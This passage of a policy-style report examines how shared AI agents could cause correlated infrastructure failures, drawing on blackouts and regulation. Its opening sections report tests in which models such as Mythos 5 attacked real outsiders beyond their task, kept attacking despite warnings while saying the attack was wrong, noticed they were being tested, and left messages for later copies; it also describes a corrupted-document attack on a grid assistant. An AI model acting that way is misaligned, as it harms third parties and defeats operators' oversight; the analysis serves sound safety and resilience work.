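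Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the malicious code, using simulated responses so that nothing could reach the internet. At that point the model was relying on a summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The additions did not lower the attack rate, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run even with all 16.

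With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, yet it still attacked when it resumed work. An explicit section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was much more effective, but the model still attacked in three of 25 runs. An operator therefore can't treat an agent's sensible answers about safety as evidence of what it will do halfway through a long job.

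Anthropic got a more encouraging result from its own PyPI incident. When it added a line to the latest tool output stating that the computer was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of these runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The difference may lie partly in where the warning appeared, since AISI had put its additions in a summary of past work. In another of Anthropic's tests, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. If placement is the reason, an agent given a safety rule at the start of a shift could be much less likely to follow it a few hours later.

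AISI also placed eight models in 100 simulated security exercises to see whether they would attack outsiders. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
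| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate is not always reassuring. GPT-5.5 made no attempts, mainly because it ran into or expected obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have attacked. The newer Claude models scored well, but they suspected they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra's high rate is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have acted differently on the real internet.

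### Three claims about copies

Some people worry that thousands of copies of a model with bad tendencies could turn on their users together. This worry combines three claims that each need separate evidence: that copies may misbehave in similar ways, that they may do so at the same time, and that they may coordinate.

Good evidence shows that copies of the same model can misbehave in the same way. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs. In the British test, four runs of Mythos 5 independently used public relay services to expose their attack tools to the internet, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

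But copies of the same model can behave differently. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 British runs, or about 21%. If twenty operators' agents all faced a situation that provoked misbehaviour this often, and each copy otherwise behaved independently, about four would misbehave. The chance of at least one misbehaving would be about 99%, but the chance of ten or more doing so would be only about 0.4%. An outage at a shared provider, by contrast, would stop all twenty. The 21% rate comes from a hacking test with safeguards off, and the rate in ordinary operations should be far lower. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI has seen no clear sign of it outside testing.

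Copies of a model need a common trigger to misbehave at the same moment, such as an update, a hidden instruction or a shared emergency. The 2026 incidents provide no evidence of such a trigger. AISI's cases fell within four days because the misbehaving runs took place in that period.

AISI and Anthropic both describe agents misbehaving on tasks that were very hard or had no permitted solution, and AISI thinks such tasks push models towards rule-breaking. A severe storm could give many operators' agents tasks like that at the same time, such as restoring a line when every approved method has failed. Nobody has tested whether agents in control rooms would then exceed their instructions, but if they did, it would be when staff had the least time to notice.

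The evidence for coordination is weakest. Anthropic found none in its four incidents, in which each copy worked alone. In the British test, however, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used what it had left. AISI calls this collaboration, though it was closer to leaving information for later agents than to following a joint plan. It did show that copies can share information without a special channel if one can write somewhere that another can read. If twenty operators' agents all used one vendor's online ticket system, they could share information there.

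### How much harm current models could do

Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models, meaning a tendency to act against people's intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Context-dependent misalignment is more relevant to the twenty operators, because a regional emergency could expose them all to the same unusual conditions.

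METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this conclusion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions.

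A judgement that rests on the models' limited capabilities has to be revisited whenever they improve, which may be soon. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from AI-driven research had also been low for the July models, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

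A catastrophe is also much more severe than the failure of one region's electricity or telephone service. A model that could not cause a catastrophe might still contribute to a regional failure if an operator gave it enough authority. With the models of December 2025, an engineer's overly broad permissions were enough for Amazon's Kiro to delete a live system.

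## From a software failure to a loss of essential services

The fourth premise, that fallbacks and buffers would not contain a shared failure, is the hardest of the four to establish. Infrastructure operators have spent decades building defences against failures of equipment and people, and an agent's mistake can cause a blackout only if it gets past these defences, most of which predate AI.

### Five layers of protection

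Suppose an agent at a grid company proposes switching off a line that carries more power than the agent's data show. Five things could still prevent a blackout.

The first layer is a limit on the agent's permissions. An agent that may only make proposals can't open the breaker itself. This layer could fail at many operators at once if a vendor shipped the same overly broad permissions to every customer, or if a faulty update disabled the software that enforces the limit. It also doesn't stop staff from carrying out bad advice themselves.

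Protection devices, such as relays, respond to physical conditions, so they work the same way whether a person or an agent made the mistake. But a relay protects customers only indirectly, because it protects a line by disconnecting it, which moves the line's load onto others. Devices with identical settings can also all act at once. Thapa and colleagues warn that AI-driven protection systems could react to one another and amplify a disturbance.

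Spare capacity lets a grid keep running after it loses one large line or power station. A shared error can exceed that capacity by disabling several lines or stations at once. It can also use up the capacity in advance, for instance if a shared demand forecast is too low.

Control-room staff can reject an agent's bad proposal, but automation bias makes them a weaker check than they appear, and a regional emergency would leave them all short of time at once. They also can't make up for a failed tool if they don't know it has failed.

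Manual operation is the last resort. In December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. Their quick recovery is good evidence against the fourth premise, at least for an attack on a few companies. Manual operation would be harder if twenty companies needed extra crews on the same day, or if dispatchers could not reach the crews by phone.

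Five layers offer less protection than they seem to if the same conditions weaken all of them. Suppose each layer fails to stop one bad decision in ten. If these failures are independent, one bad decision in 100,000 gets through all five. Now suppose each layer's overall failure rate is still one in ten, but 1% of bad decisions happen during severe regional storms, when each layer fails half the time. About one bad decision in 3,100 then gets through, roughly 30 times as many, and nearly all of these happen in storms. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same general point, that the number of safeguards is less informative than what they depend on.

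Events in 2003, 2024 and 2025 show how some of these layers fail in practice. AI agents caused none of them.

### A control room without alarms

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit parts of the northeastern United States and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the U.S. cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The trouble began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose alarm software had stopped working almost two hours before the grid collapsed.

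The alarm software appears to have stalled on one event at about 14:14, while new events piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server running it failed, and the system moved its programs to a backup server, as intended. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. An operator could repeat this mistake with AI by keeping a second model ready but giving it the first model's corrupted notes.

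FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic messages about both server failures but did not tell the control room. At 15:08 they restarted the main server and believed they had solved the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. Control-room staff saw no alarms and assumed all was well. Neighbouring grid organisations phoned to report trouble on FirstEnergy's lines, but the control-room staff discounted the calls because their own outdated information showed nothing wrong. Between 15:05 and 15:57, three of the company's biggest lines failed.

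Another major line tripped just before 16:06, and about six minutes later the northeastern grid had broken into separate islands. Staff could have done a great deal before that line tripped, but almost nothing afterwards. Investigators found that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. The staff who could have done this did not know it was necessary.

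NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, including poor management of the trees that touched the lines. The alarm software had no control over any switch, but its failure still contributed to one of the largest blackouts in North American history. A failed alarm-sorting agent could contribute to a blackout in the same way.

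FirstEnergy had one advantage over the twenty companies in the earlier example. Only its own alarms had failed, so its neighbours could see the trouble and phone to warn it. If every company in a region relied on the same agent to flag urgent alarms, and the agent missed the same kind of fault everywhere, there might be no company able to notice the trouble and warn the others.

A simple partial defence is an alarm that signals when the alarm system has failed, which FirstEnergy did not have. The task force noted that FirstEnergy's other displays still had valid measurements, so staff who knew about the failure could have checked them one by one. This would have been slow, but it would have given them a chance to spot problems.

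### Data centres that disconnected together

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a component failed on a power line in the eastern United States. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protection devices cleared all of them correctly. Yet data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched from the grid to backup power, according to NERC's review of the incident, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

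Most of this loss came from a rule that several data centres shared. Their equipment counts voltage dips and, after a set number in a short time, typically three in a minute, switches the data centre to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. The rule makes sense for a single data centre because it protects the computers from an unreliable supply, but grid staff had not expected so many data centres to apply it at once.

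Losing that much demand is a problem because power stations keep producing electricity that nobody is using, which raises the grid's frequency and voltage. This time the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz, which was harmless, and staff returned the voltage to normal by switching off some equipment.

A larger disconnection followed on 22 July 2026, when data centres in Virginia with about 3,800 megawatts of demand disconnected from the grid after a fault on a single line. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, called it the largest such event in its history. A common-cause failure set off a small cascade. Data centres with 2,970 megawatts of demand disconnected first, which raised the voltage and caused others with 1,099 megawatts to disconnect too. (These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the total.) PJM brought supply and demand back within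 limits in nine minutes, within the 30 that NERC's standards allow.

On 4 May 2026, NERC had already issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It was only the third such alert in NERC's 58 years, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The alert set out seven actions for grid companies, such as studying how much demand could disappear after a fault, but companies face no penalty for not taking them. NERC issued the alert because these disconnections happen within seconds and leave staff little or no chance to respond, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

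These events are the closest real parallel to twenty agents sharing a model. Separate facilities received the same signal, and their equipment responded in the same way at the same moment. Nobody had attacked them, and the equipment worked as designed. Agents could do something similar in a shortage if each one advised its own company to keep its spare power, which might be reasonable for each company but bad for the region.

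The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. The grid's buffers held both times, with plenty of margin. But the second loss came only two years after the first and was about two and a half times as large. The buffers may not have grown in proportion.

### The CSIRO grid scenario

Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI assistant contributes to a failure that spreads between power systems. There is no public record of such an event.

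In one scenario, an attacker corrupts a document that a transmission company's AI assistant consults, such as an engineering manual, a supplier's bulletin or notes on the layout of the grid. The assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and overloaded staff accept it.

The action may change a protection setting or an assumption about which power stations will run. This puts more strain on neighbouring systems, but nothing breaks immediately. Meanwhile, other software reuses the same false information, so the problem takes longer to find and is harder to undo.

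| Step in the scenario | Closest real precedent | How the precedent differs |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker corrupts a trusted source | The tampered SolarWinds and LiteLLM updates | The attackers altered software, and not a grid company's reference documents |
| The assistant gives unsafe advice | The public contest in which participants manipulated 22 agents | It was a test with no real grid |
| Staff accept the advice | Experiments on automation bias with simulated flights and mammograms | None involved control-room staff using a language model |
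| Strain spreads to neighbouring systems | The blackout of August 2003 | Line failures and unaware staff caused the strain |
| False information delays the response | FirstEnergy's staff trusting outdated screens in 2003 | People relied on the stale information, and no AI tool passed it on |

Each step has some precedent, though several of the precedents come from experiments, and nobody has seen the steps happen in sequence. Most attempts would probably fail at the third or fourth step. A wrong switching action will often look odd to someone who knows that part of the grid, and a grid with normal reserves can absorb one bad action.

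Simulating the proposed action is a good safeguard here, but how well it works depends on which source the attacker corrupted. A simulation should expose the danger if the false information is in a supplier's troubleshooting advice. It may miss the danger if the false information is in the notes on the grid's layout and the simulation uses the same notes.

The scenario also involves only one company, and a false switching instruction written for one grid's layout would rarely work on another. A bulletin with the wrong safe limit for a common type of transformer would affect more companies. It would still do much harm only if those companies were under strain at the same time, which is again most likely during heat waves and storms.

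### When power, networks and agents need one another

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. The cascade took about 90 seconds and cut off 25,638 megawatts of demand in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication that summarised the official report.

A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators, attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including grid oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and power stations that disconnected or rapidly cut their output (ENTSO-E, 2026). Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the panel emphasised the system's inability to control excessive voltage. The generator disconnections in Spain worsened the problem, as customer disconnections did in Virginia.

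Telephone networks failed more slowly, as their batteries ran down. In Portugal, the smallest mobile sites went offline within half an hour, and after two hours about 12% of the worst-hit operator's customers had no service, according to GSMA, the mobile operators' industry association. GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* found that disruption peaked six to eight hours after the power failed. An analysis described in TelecomTV's *Iberian outage highlights power security challenges for network operators* found that every mobile operator in Spain and Portugal had disruptions at nearly the same time.

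The blackout affected 14.6 million Portuguese subscriber connections, according to The Portugal Post's *Portugal's Internet and Phone Networks Caught in Power Grid Crisis*. Emergency calls were severely restricted on fixed lines, though they worked wherever at least one mobile network was still working, according to the telecoms regulator's findings reported in Lusa's *Portugal* (2025).

At the worst point of the blackout, customers of MEO, which had installed large batteries widely, were half as likely to lose service as customers of NOS and a sixth as likely as customers of DIGI. All three companies faced the same blackout, so the difference is evidence that a good buffer can greatly reduce the harm from a shared failure, even when it can't prevent the failure.

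The order of failures matters for AI agents because they could create a circular dependence. Agents run in data centres, which need electricity, and customers need a working network to reach them. If grid and telephone companies came to need agents to restore electricity and networks, restoring each service would depend on another. Portugal's mobile networks were at their worst six to eight hours into a twelve-hour restoration, so a repair crew that relied on a cloud-based agent on a phone would have lost access to it roughly halfway through.

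For now, several things prevent a loop in which the grid needs the agent to restart and the agent needs the grid to run. Data centres have batteries and generators, as the events in Virginia showed, and the model may run in another country that still has power. Grid companies also usually have private communication lines with their own backup power. Most importantly, staff can restart a grid without an agent, as they always have.

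Circular dependence can still develop without anyone planning it. OpenAI's engineers had a small version of this problem in December 2024, when the tools for removing a faulty program relied on the system the program had disabled. A grid company could gradually create a larger one by letting an agent keep the only up-to-date copy of the restoration plan, or by using it to work out the order for reconnecting customers. That order would matter more than it used to because, NERC warns, large data centres could cause new problems if they reconnect without control. If agents were essential to the restoration, the data centres that run them might need power before the hospitals and water pumps that would otherwise come first.

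### Skills that fade without use

Whether the loop closes depends largely on whether people can still do the work themselves. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to take over when it fails but takes away the practice they need to do that well. Takeovers usually happen in abnormal conditions, so they demand more skill than the ordinary work that automation replaced.

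The best evidence comes from aviation. In 2014 Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising a failed instrument.

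This is discouraging for control rooms, where most of the work is of the second kind. After years of working with an agent, staff would probably still know how to open a breaker, but they might be slower to work out which one to open or to notice that a reading is wrong. The staff in Ohio in 2003 needed that sort of judgement.

A study of doctors suggests that the loss of skill can be fairly quick. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the change and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the decline.

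No comparable study has followed control-room staff who work with language-model agents. Grid staff have an advantage over the doctors because they already practise emergencies on simulators. Pilots' experience suggests that such practice helps most if it includes diagnosis as well as procedure. But fading skills could themselves be a common cause of failure across companies. If twenty companies adopt agents in the same few years, their staff will lose practice over the same period. Retirements add to this loss because the people who ran the system before agents will leave, and their replacements may never have worked without one.

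The decline would also be hard to see, because companies with skilled and unskilled staff get much the same results while the agents work. The difference appears when the agents stop, and a shared outage would reveal it at every affected company on the same day.

### How severe it could become

The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 make it credible that a failure in control software could contribute to a regional loss of power lasting from hours to a few days. Such an outage would be the loss of an essential service described in the argument's conclusion, and it would also kill people. Anderson and Bell estimated in 2012 that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 deaths in New York City, many more than the accidental deaths officials had counted at the time.

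Sienicki and Sienicki, in a paper on how AI could destroy humanity, write that widespread infrastructure failure "would not by itself establish an existential outcome". They use "existential outcome" to mean human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. A blackout is normally temporary, unlike any of these outcomes. Some writers nevertheless treat AI in infrastructure as a threat to civilisation.

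They express the difference as a product. The probability of an existential outcome that involves a catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

where Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes once a catastrophe has happened. They give no values for either factor. If, purely for illustration, the chance of a catastrophe were 1% and Q were 99.9%, the result would be one in 100,000. Evidence that agents could cause large blackouts bears on the first factor, and even there it is incomplete, because a regional blackout is much smaller than the civilisation-wide catastrophe they have in mind.

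A failure could cause anything from a few days of disruption to the end of civilisation, and three conditions largely determine how severe it would be.

The first is duration, because harm grows faster than the length of the outage. A hospital with a generator can cope with the 16 hours Spain needed to restore power. After several days, it depends on fuel deliveries, which require working pumps, passable roads and a way to place the order. Water and sewage systems run into similar limits.

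The breadth of an outage matters because recovery usually relies on outside help. Spain restarted its grid partly with power from France and Morocco. If those countries had also lost power, Spain would have had to rely entirely on its own power stations that can start without an outside supply. A wide outage limits outside help with repair crews and spare parts in the same way. A shared model is a concern because a fault in it could affect companies on different continents, which no single storm could hit together.

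The third condition is that recovery fails. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how one disruption can hamper the repair of another. For example, a communications failure delays repairs, which prolongs the communications failure. They add that a society can still have the equipment and expertise but lose the ability to organise them. Circular dependence and faded skills would both make a failed recovery more likely.

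Software failures usually leave equipment intact, which is why engineers have restored power within days even after very large blackouts. Outages could last much longer if an agent or an attacker changed the settings of protection devices on many grids and then damaged the equipment they protect by overloading it. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace, and manufacturers could not quickly supply dozens at once. Few if any operators have publicly described giving a language-model agent control over protection settings, so agents do not yet seem to have the authority that the most severe outcomes would require.

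## What operators, providers and regulators can do

Few operators have given agents control over equipment, so most still have time to choose their safeguards. No safeguard works against every kind of failure. For example, limits on an agent's actions reduce the harm from bad advice but don't restore a service that is down.

### Getting through an outage

An operator can prepare for an outage at its model provider by keeping a contract with a second provider on separate infrastructure. The two services should run on different clouds and connect to users through different companies, since ChatGPT and Claude both became hard to reach when Cloudflare failed in 2025. The operator should also reserve capacity with the second provider, because the first provider's other customers will be switching at the same time. The operator then has to pay for capacity it rarely uses and test every procedure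 on both models, since instructions written for one may work less well with the other.

*The AI Resilience Gap* recommends putting a common interface between an operator's software and the models, so that the operator can switch providers more easily. Attackers can compromise such an interface, as they did with LiteLLM, so the operator also needs a way to reach at least one model without it.

A model on the operator's own machines keeps working when the provider, the cloud or the internet connection fails. It needs suitable computers, backup power and staff to maintain it, and it will usually be less capable than the best hosted models. That may not matter much for a backup, which might only have to group alarms and find the right procedures until the main service returns. But if many companies in a region keep the same open-weight model in reserve, they will all switch to it at once when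 a service they share fails, and any flaw in it will affect them all.

Manual operation needs no AI model, but a written plan for it is not enough. *The AI Resilience Gap* argues that people are a real fallback only if the company still employs enough of them, they can still do the work without AI, and they practise it regularly. Otherwise, the paper calls the fallback "fictional". It classes an AI system as substitutable if another model could take over, degradable if a manual or simpler process could, and irreducible if nothing could. An alarm-sorting agent usually starts out degradable, but it can become irreducible without anyone deciding that it should, as the people who could read the raw alarms retire.

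Practising without the agent means losing some of its help, but not much. If a control room has five crews on twelve-hour shifts, and each crew works one shift a month without the agent, the company loses the agent's help on five of about sixty shifts, or 8%. Crews who practise alone will still miss the hardest part of a shared outage, which is that neighbouring companies are short-handed too. GridEx, the exercise NERC runs every two years in which utilities respond to simulated attacks on the grid, could include a day when every company's agent stops.

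### Staged releases and pinned versions

A provider can limit the harm from a faulty update by sending it to a few customers first. If only one of the twenty companies receives it on the first day, the other nineteen still have working agents while the provider finds the fault. Cloud companies often update one region at a time, which protects the other regions but could put twenty neighbouring companies in the first group together. A provider could spread these companies across groups if it knew which customers they were.

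Staged release works only if the fault shows up before the last group receives the update. Microsoft's gateway fix ran worldwide for more than three months before it failed in November 2026. Staging also delays security fixes, so customers in the last groups stay exposed for longer.

Operators can protect themselves by pinning a version, which means using a dated release that the provider promises not to change for a set period, and by testing each new version on past incidents before adopting it. This delays improvements, and operators have to repeat the tests whenever the provider retires the old version. Pinning also keeps only the model unchanged, not the systems that run it. Bugs in those systems made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025, and a pinned version would not have helped.

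*The AI Resilience Gap* suggests catching such changes by regularly giving a model test questions with known answers, and switching to the fallback if its accuracy drops below a set level. Small tests can't do this reliably. Suppose a model normally gets 2% of questions wrong and a fault raises this to 5%. On a test of 100 questions a day, the average number of mistakes rises from two to five, but a healthy model would also make at least five mistakes about one day in twenty. On 1,000 questions, the average rises from 20 to 50, and a healthy model would almost never make 50 mistakes. Writing 1,000 realistic control-room questions is a lot of work for one company, so several could share them, although questions that leak into a model's training data are no longer a fair test.

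### Checks that do not use a language model

A second language model protects much better against outages than against bad advice. The table uses illustrative figures from earlier sections, with two services that are each down 1% of the time and two models that each approve 10% of unsafe plans.

| Failure | With one model | With two models | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage, with the providers on separate infrastructure | 1% of the time | 0.01% of the time | 100 times |
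| Outage, with both providers on a cloud that is down 0.1% of the time | 1.1% of the time | 0.11% of the time | 10 times |
| Bad advice, with a correlation of 0.26 between the models' errors | 10% of unsafe plans | 3.3% of unsafe plans | 3 times |
| Bad advice on a kind of case that every model gets wrong | All such cases | All such cases | None |

A second model can cover an outage as long as it is running, but it can catch bad advice only if it is right about a plan that the first model got wrong. Adding more models can't reduce failures below the rate at which all of them are wrong about the same plan. When the models disagree, someone also has to work out which one is right.

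A check that works differently from the language model is more likely to fail on different cases. A physics-based simulation, for example, calculates where power would flow if the operator carried out a plan. If it also misses 10% of unsafe plans, but for reasons unrelated to the language model's mistakes, only 1% of unsafe plans would pass both checks, compared with 3.3% if the second check were another language model.

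Simulations can miss some dangers. One that calculates power flows can show that switching off a line would overload a neighbouring one, but not that a repair crew is about to touch a line the plan would switch on. It also needs accurate data on the current state of the grid, and if the agent used the same data, the simulation might not reveal errors caused by it. Keeping a simulation up to date is expensive, though grid companies already do it for other purposes. A telephone company may find it harder, because an accurate copy of its network would have to include software from many vendors.

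Hard limits are simpler. Separate software blocks any action outside a fixed range, however good the agent's justification seems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend limits that an agent can't override, such as lists of forbidden commands. Hard limits work equally well against mistakes and malicious instructions, and they cost little to run.

Limits on what agents may do without approval are hard to set. The right action in an emergency can be extreme. In 2003, FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by cutting off power to part of the Cleveland area, and any sensible limit would have stopped an agent from doing that alone. Staff therefore need a quick way to go beyond the limit. A limit that is safe for one company can also be too loose for a region, and reviewers would miss this if they looked at each company separately. If each of twenty agents may move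 up to 50 megawatts without approval, a shared error could move 1,000 megawatts at once, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### Bounded deployment and reversible actions

An operator can't rule out that an attacker will compromise its model, so it also has to limit what a compromised agent could do. Thapa and colleagues call this bounded deployment, which means restricting an AI system's authority, its connections and how far the effects of its actions can spread. Their definition includes narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, human approval and a way to undo changes.

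For an alarm-sorting agent, this could mean a connection that lets it read alarms but not send commands, and permission to draft work orders but not issue them. An attacker who poisoned the model behind twenty such agents could still make all of them give bad advice, but could not use them to open a breaker. The attacker might also get them to leak what they read, such as the layout of the grid, so the operator has to restrict where they can send data.

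The main drawback is that a bounded agent saves less work. Human approval takes an especially large amount of time if staff do it carefully. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a twelve-hour shift and each takes three minutes to check properly. One person would spend ten hours checking, and would probably start approving requests unread long before the shift ended. Operators therefore do better to require approval only for the few actions that could do serious harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise sorting actions by their likely impact and by how easily staff can reverse them. They also say that the operator or designer, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

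Before an operator counts an action as reversible, it should know how long the reversal takes and whether the tools for it would still work. Staff can close a breaker seconds after an agent opens it, but they can't undo a cascade that started in between. A network company can restore an old configuration if it saved a copy and the new configuration hasn't cut off the connection needed to restore it. During OpenAI's December 2024 outage, the tools for reversing the change did not work.

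### The Five Eyes guidance

The fullest official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published on 1 May 2026. It was the alliance's first joint guidance specifically on agents, according to *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories.

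- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires.
- Design and configuration risks come from an insecure setup, such as software that checks an agent's permissions only when it starts.
- Behaviour risks are unintended actions. An agent that has to keep a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components, which can spread a fault from one to another.
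- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent or decision caused a mistake.

The agencies think agents may behave unexpectedly until standards and testing methods improve. Until then, they advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also recommend giving an agent more independence only as evidence accumulates, and being able to withdraw that independence. This is sound advice for control rooms, where preventing a blackout matters much more than saving a few minutes on routine work.

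Nearly all of the guidance concerns security within one organisation. It uses "systemic risks" to mean failures that spread through one organisation's connected agents and tools. Its advice on working with others is to share threat information, pool test results and coordinate with the big AI developers. It does not discuss what should happen if most operators in a region depend on the same model provider. An operator could follow every recommendation and still lose its agent at the same time as neighbouring operators that use the same provider.

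Some recommendations would help with shared dependence indirectly. The agencies want organisations to keep a register of outside components and to ask suppliers for a list of what their software contains. An operator that did both might discover that its alarm assistant and its maintenance planner use the same model.

The agencies suggest having agents check one another's outputs. They accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and add a person only when the stakes are high. This advice could mislead operators because the agencies don't say that the agents should use different models. If the agents all run on one model, their agreement may add very little assurance.

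The guidance is not binding, but it could influence rules that are. Crowell & Moring reports that the US Defense Department plans mandatory security requirements for the AI it buys, and that Congress wants these requirements to draw on existing cybersecurity documents as far as possible. The firm thinks the guidance may well be one of those documents.

### What regulators can see and require

Regulators usually hold a company responsible for its own operations, on the assumption that it understands and controls the risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that this assumption fails for agents. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the user knows the task but may never hear of the weaknesses. The paper concludes that regulation has to reach the suppliers as well. (Microsoft helped pay for the research, although the conclusion would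 mean more regulation for companies like Microsoft.)

Finance has gone furthest in this direction. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. The European supervisory authorities used these registers to find the suppliers on which the sector depends most, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical. These include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data-centre, telecoms and financial-technology companies, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

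Each designated supplier has a lead overseer from one of the three European authorities, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* The overseer can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. It can penalise a supplier for withholding information, but not for ignoring a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to stop using a supplier, but that would cut off many customers at once. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that some designations cover only a supplier's EU subsidiary, and that the authorities' control over American cloud companies could still be limited.

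Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual DORA report, according to Walker (2026) in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. The report gives financial authorities data on supplier failures that nobody has for power grids.

None of the 19 providers designated under DORA is a specialist AI developer. DORA may already reach some models indirectly, because the big cloud companies sell them. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under DORA's direct oversight, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) attributes this to financial firms' growing dependence on these developers. This was a signal of intent, and no designation has followed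 yet.

The United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties". Under a 2023 law, the Treasury may designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The financial regulators can then set rules for the supplier, including duties to test its resilience and report incidents. They published those rules in November 2024, but in July 2026 *The AI Resilience Gap* still described the designation of major AI and cloud providers as something commentators expected. British financial firms also have to decide how much disruption to each important service is tolerable, and show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. This duty applies whatever the cause of the disruption, including an AI model.

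The EU AI Act gives authorities much more power over models but less information about who depends on those models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and restrict sales. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. But these powers would not give the Commission a list of the grid companies that use a particular model.

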